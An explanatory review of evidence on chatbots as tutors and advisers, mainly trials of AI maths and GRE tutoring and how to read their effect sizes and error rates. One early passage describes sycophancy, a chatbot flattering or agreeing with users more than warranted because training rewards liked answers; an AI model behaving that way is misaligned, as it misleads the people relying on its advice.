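# Can chatbots be reliable personal tutors, coaches and therapists? The evidence on accuracy, consistency and harm

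## What a reliable tutor, coach or therapist would have to do

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which developers first train on very large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation, and then train further to answer people. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and people soon began using it for work previously done by tutors, coaches and therapists. They ask for help with algebra, advice on whether to leave a job or see a doctor, and comfort after a bad day. Researchers have since run trials and tests of how well chatbots do this work, and some of the apparent failures have led to court cases.

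### How many people use chatbots this way

More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to usage data released by its maker, OpenAI, in *From asking to doing* (2026). Estimates for the United States differ. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. In May, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Differences in question wording and sampling probably explain more of that gap than three months of growth does.

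Most of this use is for everyday tasks. In the February survey, 42% of adults said they used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. The share who use them for emotional support falls from 20% at ages 18 to 29 to 2% at 65 and over, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

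Schoolwork is one of the main uses younger people make of chatbots. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed in autumn 2025 had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and 12% had sought emotional support or advice. The widest survey of young people is Gallup's, which covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% of them had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Only 7% of Americans under 30 told Pew they used chatbots for companionship. The two surveys covered different countries and ages, and "companion" is so loosely defined that neither figure deserves much weight alone.

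About 10% of ChatGPT messages asked for tutoring or teaching and only 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection, according to a 2025 OpenAI analysis summarised in ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. But a small share of messages can come from a large share of people. Healthcare accounts for a little over 5% of messages, yet one in four regular users asks about it in a given week, according to OpenAI figures reported in Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*.

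### How a chatbot produces an answer

Suppose a student asks why dividing by a half makes a number bigger. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. "Because" might get 40%, "Dividing" 25%, and thousands of others tiny probabilities. The program then draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many newer models first write out intermediate reasoning in the same way, and some can run a calculation or search the web, which helps with accuracy.

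A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Usually only the phrasing changes, but sometimes a different word early in the answer leads to different advice. This way of generating text also has no built-in step that checks a sentence against the facts. A likely continuation is often true, because much of the training text is accurate and developers reward correct answers in later training. But they also reward answers that people like, which is one source of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than is warranted.

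The user's question is only part of the text a model receives. The text begins with hidden instructions from the developer, called the system prompt. The developer may tell the model to act as a patient maths tutor, to give hints but no full solutions, or to direct anyone who mentions self-harm to a helpline. The conversation so far follows. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when a conversation outgrows the window, the product has to drop or condense the older part. If a student says in the first hour that she never learned fractions, that remark may be gone by the fifth. Many products also store notes about the user, for example about an illness or a recent divorce, and insert them into later conversations as memory.

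This complicates testing, because a researcher who asks one question from a new account gives the model different text than a user who has confided in it for months. Even if the researcher's result is sound, it may be a poor guide to the answers that user will get.

It also matters which product a study used. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, which answers on any subject. A purpose-built tool is one adapted or trained for a single role, such as tutoring or therapy. It may use the same underlying model as ChatGPT with different hidden instructions, or its makers may have trained the model further, for example on dialogues that therapists wrote. A good result for a purpose-built therapy tool is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT would do as well. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, suspect that most people who want support use the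 general-purpose products.

### What "reliable" means

The word runs together four questions, and studies seldom answer more than two of them at once.

- Are the answers correct? For algebra a marker can settle this. For advice on a marriage the nearest substitute is whether qualified professionals would find the answer acceptable.
- Do the answers stay the same, both when different people ask the same thing and over the course of a long conversation?
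- Do users end up better off than they would have been otherwise? "Otherwise" might mean no help at all, a search engine, a textbook or a human tutor, and a chatbot can beat one of these and lose to another.
- How often does someone come to harm, and how badly?

A good score on one of these doesn't guarantee a good score on the others. A chatbot can give the same wrong dose every time. It can solve every homework problem correctly for a student who copies the solutions and learns nothing. It can also help most users a little and seriously harm one, and the average result will still look fine.

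User satisfaction is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot meets any of the four requirements. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) found that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health consider the information helpful. But people who look something up because they don't know it will have trouble noticing a wrong answer.

Human professionals also do more than answer questions. A tutor who sees a wrong answer tries to work out which misunderstanding produced it, and may conclude that it began in an earlier chapter. Therapists and doctors spend much of their time finding out what the problem is, and it is often not the one the client first describes. They also see the person again and change the plan if it has not worked. A chatbot typically responds only when the user writes, so if the user stops writing, it gets no information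 about whether they recovered, gave up or got worse.

Professionals also owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming the people they serve. A licensed therapist must keep confidences, with exceptions for serious danger, and can lose the licence for misconduct. ITPro reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned users against treating ChatGPT as a therapist because their conversations have no legal confidentiality. But human tutors make mistakes, some therapy fails, and many people can afford neither, so their realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all.

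### What each kind of evidence can show

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to conditions by chance so that they can attribute later differences in outcome to the conditions themselves. Luettgau and colleagues gave 2,302 people in the United Kingdom a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, each under different hidden instructions. The control group, which did not get what was being tested, talked to the same model about their hobbies. This design can separate the effect of discussing a problem from the effect of a pleasant chat, but it cannot show whether either is better than no chatbot at all, because everyone in the trial used one.

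Trials are slow, and ethics limits them. No review board would let researchers randomly assign suicidal people to a chatbot that might answer badly, and Luettgau and colleagues used a single structured session with the general population partly for safety. To test dangerous situations, researchers use simulated users, which are programs or scripts that play the student or patient. They can run the same scenario hundreds of times and repeat it on a new model within days of its release. These tests measure the chatbot's replies, not their effect on anyone's grades or mood, and a scripted patient may be more coherent, or give up sooner, than a real one.

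Tests on this scale produce more text than people can read, so researchers often have another language model score it, and those scores need to be checked against the judgment of human experts. In the UK trial, clinicians, career coaches and counsellors rated sample replies, and the team trained a small model on their ratings. The model separated safe from harmful replies with 96% accuracy, but placed replies correctly on a five-step scale of harm only 70% of the time. If fewer than one reply in a thousand is harmful, a grader that errs on 4% of replies will flag many more safe replies than harmful ones, and people have to read all the replies it flags.

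Logs of real conversations can show what people ask and what chatbots answer without the artificiality of a test, but they rarely show what happens afterwards, such as whether a student passed an exam. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It covers only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves, which excludes most schools and employers with their own contracts. Surveys can cover more of people's lives, but it is hard to establish cause from them. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but could not tell whether the loneliness led to the AI use or the reverse.

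A case report is a detailed account of what happened to one person, and may come from a doctor, a journalist or a lawsuit. With a full transcript, it can show that a certain kind of failure is possible, and it is often the first sign of a problem that no trial was designed to detect. It cannot show how often the failure happens, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well. It also cannot show by itself what would have happened to that person without the chatbot.

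### Reading the size of an effect

Trials measure outcomes on different scales, such as exam marks or depression questionnaires. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. For example, if the control group averages 60 marks on an exam, with an SD of 15, and students with a chatbot tutor average 63, the effect is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would lift a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and a gain of 0.5 SD would lift the same student to about the 69th.

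A weakness of this unit is that it depends on how spread out the marks are. In a class with less variation, where the SD is 10, the same three marks would count as 0.3 SD although nobody had learned any more. Each estimate also has a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. If the estimate is 0.2 SD and the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.45, the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a substantial gain.

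### Small error rates over many replies

Averages and per-reply error rates are poor measures of rare harm. Suppose each reply has a probability p of going seriously wrong, and failures are independent. A single reply is then fine with probability 1 − p, and all n replies are fine with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a tutor gives a badly misleading explanation only once in 1,000 replies, a student has about a 2% chance of getting one in a session of 20 replies, and a 63% chance over 50 sessions. If a million students each have one session on the same day, about 20,000 of them will get a badly misleading explanation.

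In the UK trial, Luettgau and colleagues reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of everything GPT-4o wrote was potentially harmful. A filter had caught these replies before participants saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 people, or 0.96%, would have seen at least one after only 20 minutes of conversation. That is about ten times the rate per reply. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the manual review removed false alarms but could not find harmful replies that the grader missed.

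The formula is only a rough guide, because real failures are not independent. A model that is wrong about one topic may give wrong answers to every student who asks about it and to nobody else. When failures cluster like this, fewer people encounter one than the formula predicts, but those who do are likely to encounter several. A mistake can also make the same mistake more likely later in a conversation, because the model generates each reply from text that includes its earlier replies.

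## AI help with schoolwork: trials in Turkey, Tennessee and elsewhere

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. One group practised mathematics using an ordinary chat window with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which would answer whatever they typed. A second group used the same model with guardrails, so that it gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the solutions. The control group had textbooks and notes. The practice took four 90-minute sessions and covered about 15% of the curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. All three groups then took a test without any help.

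During practice, students with the unrestricted chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than the control group, and students with the chatbot that gave hints solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. But on the test, the unrestricted group scored 17% lower than the control group, and the group with hints did about as well as the control group.

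Students had the chatbot's help during practice but not on the test, so their practice scores didn't measure what they could do alone. Bastani and colleagues think students leaned on GPT-4 as a "crutch", their word in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

The hints removed the loss because students had no solution to copy, but it is less clear why they produced no gain. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that students may have lost interest once they realised that the chatbot would not give them the answers. That seems unlikely, because the students solved more than twice as many practice problems. The experiment can't settle the question, but the hints may have given away too much. If a hint reveals which formula to use, students practise only the calculation, while the test also requires them to choose the formula.

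These results concern a 2023 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, but newer models may still cause the same harm. They make fewer mistakes in maths, so a student who copies from them will get even more practice problems right without learning to solve them. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), found no significant difference in learning between studies that used GPT-3.5 and those that used GPT-4, although GPT-4 is much better at reasoning.

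Many studies of AI tutors could not have detected the Turkish result. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 of them. It found that 87.5% assessed the quality of the tutoring, such as whether the tutor spotted a mistake and gave useful guidance, but only 38.6% measured any later result for the learner or the task.

### Undergraduates who learned more with ChatGPT

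An experiment with ordinary ChatGPT in spring 2025 had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. About half could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o open on their screens. The control group could use Google, Wikipedia and the library's website. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later, without advance notice, they took a longer test and wrote a second essay, also without help.

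On the first test, the control group answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points, or 0.28 SD. A week later, the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. The confidence interval for the later gain runs from about −0.01 to 0.44 SD, so the data don't quite rule out no gain at all. The second essays were also 0.24 SD better, with similar uncertainty. These figures are averages over everyone who was allowed to use AI, including the roughly 30% who chose not to, so the effect on those who used it was probably larger.

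Students with access to AI broke the rules of the first test more often, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the second test a week later, so its result is more trustworthy, though less precise.

Contractor and Reyes also had a research assistant read the ChatGPT logs and classify how each student used it. Of the students who used ChatGPT, 61% used it as a tutor, mostly asking it to explain things, 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. Graders rated the first essays of the students who let ChatGPT do the work 1.5 SD above the control group's. A week later, on their own, these students wrote slightly worse essays than the control group, and their test scores were 0.24 SD lower, though the test-score estimate is very imprecise. The students who used ChatGPT as a tutor scored 0.34 SD above the control group on the first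 test and 0.24 SD above it on the second.

These students chose how to use ChatGPT, so we can't conclude from their scores that students should ask for explanations and write their own essays. Someone with no interest in carbon capture is more likely to let ChatGPT write the essay and to forget the topic within a week, and might have scored just as badly without AI. The group that let ChatGPT do the work also had only six or seven people, judging by the percentages that Contractor and Reyes give.

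Experiments that randomly steer people towards one kind of use avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four, learners steered towards doing their own thinking later scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher than those with freer use of the same tool. One of the four is the Turkish experiment, where the gap between the two chatbot groups was 0.18 SD. The other two experiments found no clear difference in test scores. So the way students use a chatbot probably affects how much they learn, but the Middlebury logs are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

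The students were bad at judging how much AI helped. Those with access to it scored better than the control group but rated their own knowledge no higher. Students in the control group guessed that AI would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect.

### Why the two results differ

The Turkish and Middlebury experiments differed in several ways, and nobody has varied these one at a time. The choice of model is unlikely to explain their different results, since both GPT-4 and GPT-4o would write out a full answer on request. Saved time probably doesn't explain them either, since the Turkish students practised in sessions of fixed length and both Middlebury groups used nearly all of their 35 minutes.

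The kind of work seems to matter more. People learn to solve maths problems mainly by solving them, so a chatbot that supplies the solution takes away the practice students need. The Middlebury tests asked about facts and mechanisms, which students can pick up by reading. Compared with the control group, students with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time writing, by about 5 percentage points, and a larger share reading and searching, by about 4 points. Letting ChatGPT do some of the writing may have left them more time for the reading and searching that helped on the test.

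The students were also very different. The Middlebury group had an average SAT score of 1386 out of 1600, and more than 80% of students at the college already used AI. Those in the group knew from the start that they would have to show what they had learned, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. This gave them a reason to ask for explanations. When ChatGPT was about a year old, a 15-year-old with a page of exercises to finish may just have asked for the answers.

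Homework differs from both experiments because students at home can stop as soon as they finish. Contractor and Reyes warn against concluding from their result that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall. They cite research by Strömberg and colleagues on Chinese secondary students, in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as other students scored the same. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between types of user at Middlebury, but the result is what we would expect if the harm comes from skipped work.

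Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments that gave people an AI tool and then tested them without it. The average gain was 0.19 SD (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). That is encouraging, but many experiments in this field test purpose-built tools, so the average is weak evidence of how much students learn when they use ChatGPT.

### Khanmigo: a tutor that students rarely asked

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the longest trial of an AI tutor in ordinary schools, which ran in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, between 2024 and 2026. The trial used daily remedial maths sessions, which students below grade level attend in small groups for 25 to 40 minutes. It randomly assigned one or two of the three grades in each school to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and practice problems, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available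 in a chat window. Khanmigo uses OpenAI's models (GPT-4 at its launch in 2023) and has guardrails that make it withhold answers and ask guiding questions. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which included other maths software in 14 of the 18 schools.

Over a school year, students in the Khan Academy grades gained about 0.06 SD more than the others, enough to lift an average student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year (indistinguishable from zero) and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more. The second-year figure is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.16 SD.

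In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, stresses a larger estimate from the same paper, 0.14 SD for students who took part for the whole of the second year. Many students left the remedial sessions as their scores improved, and those in the Khan Academy grades took part for about 60% of the time on average. Dividing 0.084 by 0.6 gives 0.14. This calculation assumes that the programme stopped helping students once they left. If they kept some benefit, the effect on those who took part was smaller than 0.14 SD.

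Neither number measures the effect of the AI tutor, because the trial changed several things at once, including the amount of practice and how well the problems matched each student's level. Oreopoulos and Low compared the gain with earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo. That research found a gain of about 0.005 SD per hour of practice on average, and 0.009 in classrooms that used the time well. The gain in the Tennessee trial was 0.007 SD per hour, so the practice alone could account for all of it.

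The usage records make this the more likely explanation. For 563 students in the second year, Oreopoulos and Low could match every message to Khanmigo with the exercise the student was working on. Almost all of them (96%) wrote to it at least once, but half did so on no more than a third of their practice days, and in no more than 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake.

Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Just over 39% were bare answers to a question from Khanmigo, such as a number with no explanation. Clicks on suggested prompts made up 24%, and replies like "idk" or requests for the answer made up 13%. About 9% had nothing to do with the exercise. The bare answers are hard to interpret, because Khanmigo works by asking questions and a short reply may be what it asked for. But even if all of them reflected thought, students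 sent no messages about most of their mistakes.

Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open automatically in January 2026, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it, which suggests that they weren't simply overlooking the button. Asking for help takes effort, and a student who is lost may not know what to ask. Students also made little use of another AI tutoring programme, according to a Stanford centre's study described by LA School Report. They were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions, but averaged about two minutes a week in one school district and five in another.

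A small effect can still be worth paying for if it is cheap. The Khan Academy licence cost about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring typically costs several thousand dollars and raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year, according to Oreopoulos and Low. Their trial did not compare Khanmigo directly with human tutors, unlike the LearnLM trial in British schools, which made that comparison for a different AI tutor.

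### Help that arrives after a mistake

A tutor could step in when students don't ask for help. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested this in the same Tennessee district in March 2026, with more than 6,000 students in 20 middle schools. They built a maths practice platform called NUMI, which teachers used for one lesson of about 50 minutes. All the students watched a short video and solved problems, and could read a worked solution after a mistake. Half of them also had an AI tutor, which offered a hint for getting started. The tutor also required students to go through the solution with it after some of their mistakes, according to the team's plan in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials.

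The team also randomly chose half the students, both with and without AI, to answer three problems in a row correctly before they could move on. The others could move on when they liked. The idea was that students who can't skip ahead have more reason to find out what they did wrong.

During the lesson, the three-in-a-row rule led students without AI to complete 4.6 more problems in the first exercise and made them 29 percentage points more likely to get three in a row right. But a week later, they did no better on a test than students who had been free to move on, so, as in Turkey, success in practice was a poor guide to learning. Some may have reached three in a row by luck, or by repeating a procedure that they soon forgot.

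The AI tutor had almost the opposite effect on practice. Students who had it worked more slowly and got through about one fewer problem in the first exercise, but they answered more accurately and were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. A week later, among students under the three-in-a-row rule, those with AI were about 3 percentage points more likely to correctly answer the question on the topic of their first exercise. AI made essentially no difference on the matching question from a topic they had not practised, which suggests that the gain came from the lesson.

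Three points would be a respectable gain from one lesson, since practising that exercise without AI or the three-in-a-row rule added only about 4. But the estimate is imprecise and could easily be due to chance. The test had four questions, one for each type of exercise, which is too few to measure small differences in learning well.

*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, November 2026) found a clearer effect, though with adults. The researchers recruited 400 Americans online who could not write an equation for the fencing around a field, and gave them three similar practice problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer. A second group also got a general explanation, and a third got both, plus an explanation of their own mistake, which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote on the spot. The fourth group chatted with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which withheld the answer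 and asked smaller questions to lead them to it.

The conversation took nearly twice as long as reading an explanation, as the researchers had predicted, but it also taught more, which they had not expected. People in that group corrected 64% of their errors during the conversation. On later questions like the ones they had practised, they scored 0.24 SD higher than people who had read explanations. They also found the session less frustrating. The personalised explanations were no better than the general ones, and neither kind reliably beat seeing only the correct answer.

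This result doesn't fit well with the usual argument for AI tutors, that they can explain things to each student individually. In this experiment the explanation added little, and the benefit came from making people try again. But the extra time may account for some of that benefit, and a group that spent the same time on additional practice problems would have been a useful comparison. The test also came at the end of the same 20-minute or so session, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone remembered the method a week later.

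### Choosing the next problem

A tutor also decides what a student should work on next, which a chatbot that waits for questions doesn't do. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an algorithm for this in a Python course at ten high schools in Taipei from January to June 2025. The 770 students whose results were analysed all had the same chatbot, which was meant to withhold answers until a student had made a real effort. Half solved practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, and for the other half the algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

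To do this, the algorithm estimated how well each student had started on a topic, how good they could become and how fast they were improving. After each problem, it updated these estimates using the number of serious attempts and the quality of the student's conversation with the chatbot, both judged by a language model. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems, picked the one with the best predicted final performance and gave the student the first problem in it.

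On a written exam without digital devices, students whose problems the algorithm had chosen scored 0.15 SD higher (confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some programming gained nothing. The adaptive and comparison groups completed almost the same number of problems. But the adaptive group spent about an hour on each module, while the comparison group spent half an hour or less, according to The Hechinger Report. Chung and colleagues estimate that this extra engagement accounts for nearly all of the gain, but they did not randomly assign engagement, so they can't be sure it was the cause.

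They also describe the gain of 0.15 SD as equal to six to nine months of schooling. This conversion uses a World Bank framework in which students in high-performing countries improve by 0.2 to 0.3 SD a year. It is a poor fit for a first course in Python, where a beginner can improve a great deal in a few weeks. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

Everyone in the trial had the chatbot, so the result shows the value of the algorithm, not the chatbot. It also shows only what the algorithm can do for willing students, who had volunteered for an optional course and could use the certificate they earned by passing it in college applications. The students in the Khanmigo trial were there because they had fallen behind in maths, and may have been less willing to spend twice as long on the same problems.

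## AI tutors compared with human tutors

The trials described so far compared AI tutors with textbooks, web searches or other software, so they can't show whether AI could replace a human tutor. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 2,383 adults in the summer of 2026. The study comes from Handshake AI, and its participants came from the careers platform for students that Handshake AI's parent company runs.

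Each participant took a 27-question test modelled on the GRE, an exam that many graduate schools use for admissions. The test covered either mathematics (the quantitative section) or vocabulary and reading (the verbal section). After about five minutes going over their mistakes, participants spent an hour working with an AI tutor, working with a human tutor, or watching videos unrelated to the GRE. Then they took a second test with new questions of the same difficulty.

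The human tutors had either written GRE questions for a testing company or taught GRE preparation for at least five years. They taught over video calls and could share their screens. The 13 AI tutors were general-purpose models given short instructions, and they taught by typed chat. They included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, along with cheaper models such as GPT-5.4 mini. Both kinds of tutor saw the student's mistakes on the first test, and neither saw the second test.

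The control group, who watched the videos, improved by 7.8 percentage points, presumably because they had gone over their mistakes and were taking the test for the second time. Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 points more than the control group (confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. Students with a human tutor improved by 7.04 points more than the control group. A separate calculation, which also allowed for the order of the two tests, put the AI group 0.58 points behind the human group (90% confidence interval for AI minus human, −2.18 to 1.03).

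### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference between two groups that is large enough to matter. An ordinary statistical test checks only whether the data rule out a difference of zero. A study may fail to rule that out because it was too small, so an ordinary test can't show that the groups did equally well.

Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. Northcutt and colleagues chose a quarter of the standard deviation of the learning gains. The standard deviation was about 16.36 points, so the margin was about 4.09 points.

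They then tested whether the AI tutors could be worse than the human tutors by 4.09 points or more, and whether they could be better by that much. If the data make both unlikely, at the 5% level each, only differences smaller than that margin remain plausible, and researchers call the groups equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin (90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end). Here the interval runs from −2.18 to 1.03, well inside the margin of −4.09 to 4.09.

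But 4.09 points is a generous margin, because students with human tutors outscored those shown irrelevant videos by only 7.04 points. In a precise enough study, an AI tutor would have passed even if it gave students less than half the benefit of a human tutor. The interval is more informative. At its lower end, students would gain about 30% less with an AI tutor than with a human one (2.18 of 7.04 points), and at its upper end they would gain slightly more.

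The result also differed between the two sections, though that difference could be due to chance. In mathematics the AI group was 0.88 points ahead, and the whole interval (−1.80 to 3.56) was within that section's equivalence margin of 4.14. In the verbal section the AI group was 2.19 points behind (−4.31 to −0.07). That interval extends past the margin of 3.89, so the test did not establish equivalence. It is also entirely below zero, which is some evidence that the human tutors taught verbal questions better.

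### Nine human tutors in each section

Only 140 of the 2,469 sessions in the analysis had a human tutor. Nine tutors taught in each section, and some had as many as 21 students. Students who share a tutor share that tutor's strengths and weaknesses, so they reveal less about human tutors in general than the same number of students with different tutors would.

To allow for this, the researchers grouped human tutoring sessions that shared a tutor or student, directly or through other sessions. This produced seven groups, one of which held 102 of the 140 sessions. That left 1.59 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information available for estimating the uncertainty, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

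The reported interval looks too narrow. The other published figures would imply an interval of roughly −2.7 to 1.6 if every session were independent, and allowing for students who shared a tutor normally widens an interval. Even so, −2.7 to 1.6 fits inside the equivalence margin. Equivalence also held when the researchers left out each tutor in turn, and when they left out everyone who had taken part twice. A cruder check, which grouped students by tutor but ignored their starting scores, did not establish equivalence in either section. The overall result is probably right for these particular tutors, but they are too few to represent human tutors in general.

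The second test came on the same day, so the study can't show how much either group remembered later. Same-day gains may not last, as with the three-in-a-row rule in Tennessee, and few studies check whether they do. Of the 88 studies Adak and colleagues reviewed, 10 measured learning, and only one met their strict standard for showing that it lasted or carried over to new material.

The study also had no group that spent the hour practising GRE problems without a tutor. Students with an AI tutor answered about 21 practice problems each, and that practice may explain much of their lead over people who watched videos.

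It's also unclear how the difference between speech and typing affected the result, since a tutor on a video call can hear a student hesitate, but a student in a typed chat can reread an explanation. The comparison is still useful for someone choosing between the two services as they are usually sold.

Handshake AI paid participants $50 and required them to stay for the full hour. The analysis left out those who barely used their AI tutor, though including them hardly changed the result. Students in the Khanmigo trial rarely wrote to their tutor, so an AI tutor that matches a human in a paid session may still achieve much less in a school.

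The company also funded the study, and its conclusion that AI is "as good as expert human tutors" for GRE gains is too strong given the verbal result. But the data and code are public, so other researchers can try different margins and methods.

Northcutt and colleagues calculate that Gemma 4 31B, a small Google model, is 918 times cheaper than a human tutor per point gained, at about 7 cents a session against $75. Gemma narrowly passed its own equivalence test, with an interval from −3.93 to 1.75, but it was one of 12 AI tutors that the researchers tested without correcting for the number of tests. The 918 figure also includes, for both tutors, the 7.8 points that the control group gained without tutoring. Gemma is still more than 800 times cheaper after subtracting those points, so it could be good value for a student who can't afford a human tutor, even if it teaches somewhat worse.

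### LearnLM: an AI tutor under supervision

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes an earlier comparison, which Google ran with Eedi, a British mathematics platform, in May and June 2025. The trial had 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools. The AI tutor was LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained further for teaching.

When students got the first question of a unit wrong, some saw a hint that Eedi had written in advance. For the others, one of 17 qualified teachers opened a chat. Whether the teacher wrote the messages alone or supervised LearnLM was decided at random. A supervising teacher could approve, edit or replace each LearnLM draft before the student saw it.

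| Share of students who succeeded at | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat the hints. LearnLM outperformed human tutors by 5.5 percentage points on the next topic, but the 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) runs from −1.4 to 12.4. LearnLM was therefore probably better than human tutors, but it may have been no better or slightly worse. Because a teacher checked every message, the trial compared a teacher working with AI to a teacher working without it.

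The teachers approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. About 44% of all their edits adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had found the answer. Another 34% made a message clearer or more accurate, and 20% changed its tone.

Five drafts, or about 0.14%, contained factual errors. In three, LearnLM misstated the student's answer or a detail of the problem. One contained a mathematical mistake, and one switched to Chinese. The reviewers found these errors among the drafts teachers had changed, so the count would not include any mistake a teacher overlooked.

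LearnLM's task was also unusually easy. Eedi's questions are multiple choice, and the platform gave the model the correct solution and an explanation of the misunderstanding behind each wrong option. A student who types a homework problem into a chatbot provides none of this.

Teachers in the trial approved every message before students received it, so the trial can't support the conclusion in *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, a research summary from Stanford, that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". If 76.4% of drafts need no real correction, and problems occur independently, the chance that all five drafts in a conversation need none is 0.764⁵, or about 26%.

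Most of those corrections would not concern false statements. Without supervision, LearnLM would probably have told students little that was wrong, but more of them might have become frustrated and lost interest. One teacher said that students "lost complete interest in the question" when the questioning went on too long. Newer models may frustrate students less. In the experiment by Asher and colleagues, adults found an unsupervised Gemini 3.5 Flash less frustrating than written explanations, but the researchers paid them and limited each chat to eight replies from the tutor.

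AI can also advise a human tutor instead of talking to the student. The Stanford summary describes a spring 2024 trial of one such system, Tutor CoPilot, with 1,000 primary school students. Tutor CoPilot suggested three replies, which the tutor could use, edit or ignore. Students whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was up to 9 points for students of weaker or less experienced tutors.

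### AI tutors compared with ordinary lessons

A trial by Kestin and colleagues, published in 2025, tested an AI tutor in a Harvard physics course. The tutor, which its makers had given detailed course content, improved performance and engagement, according to *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026). The trial compared it with active learning in class, where students work on problems during the lesson, so the result doesn't show how the AI tutor would compare with a human tutor.

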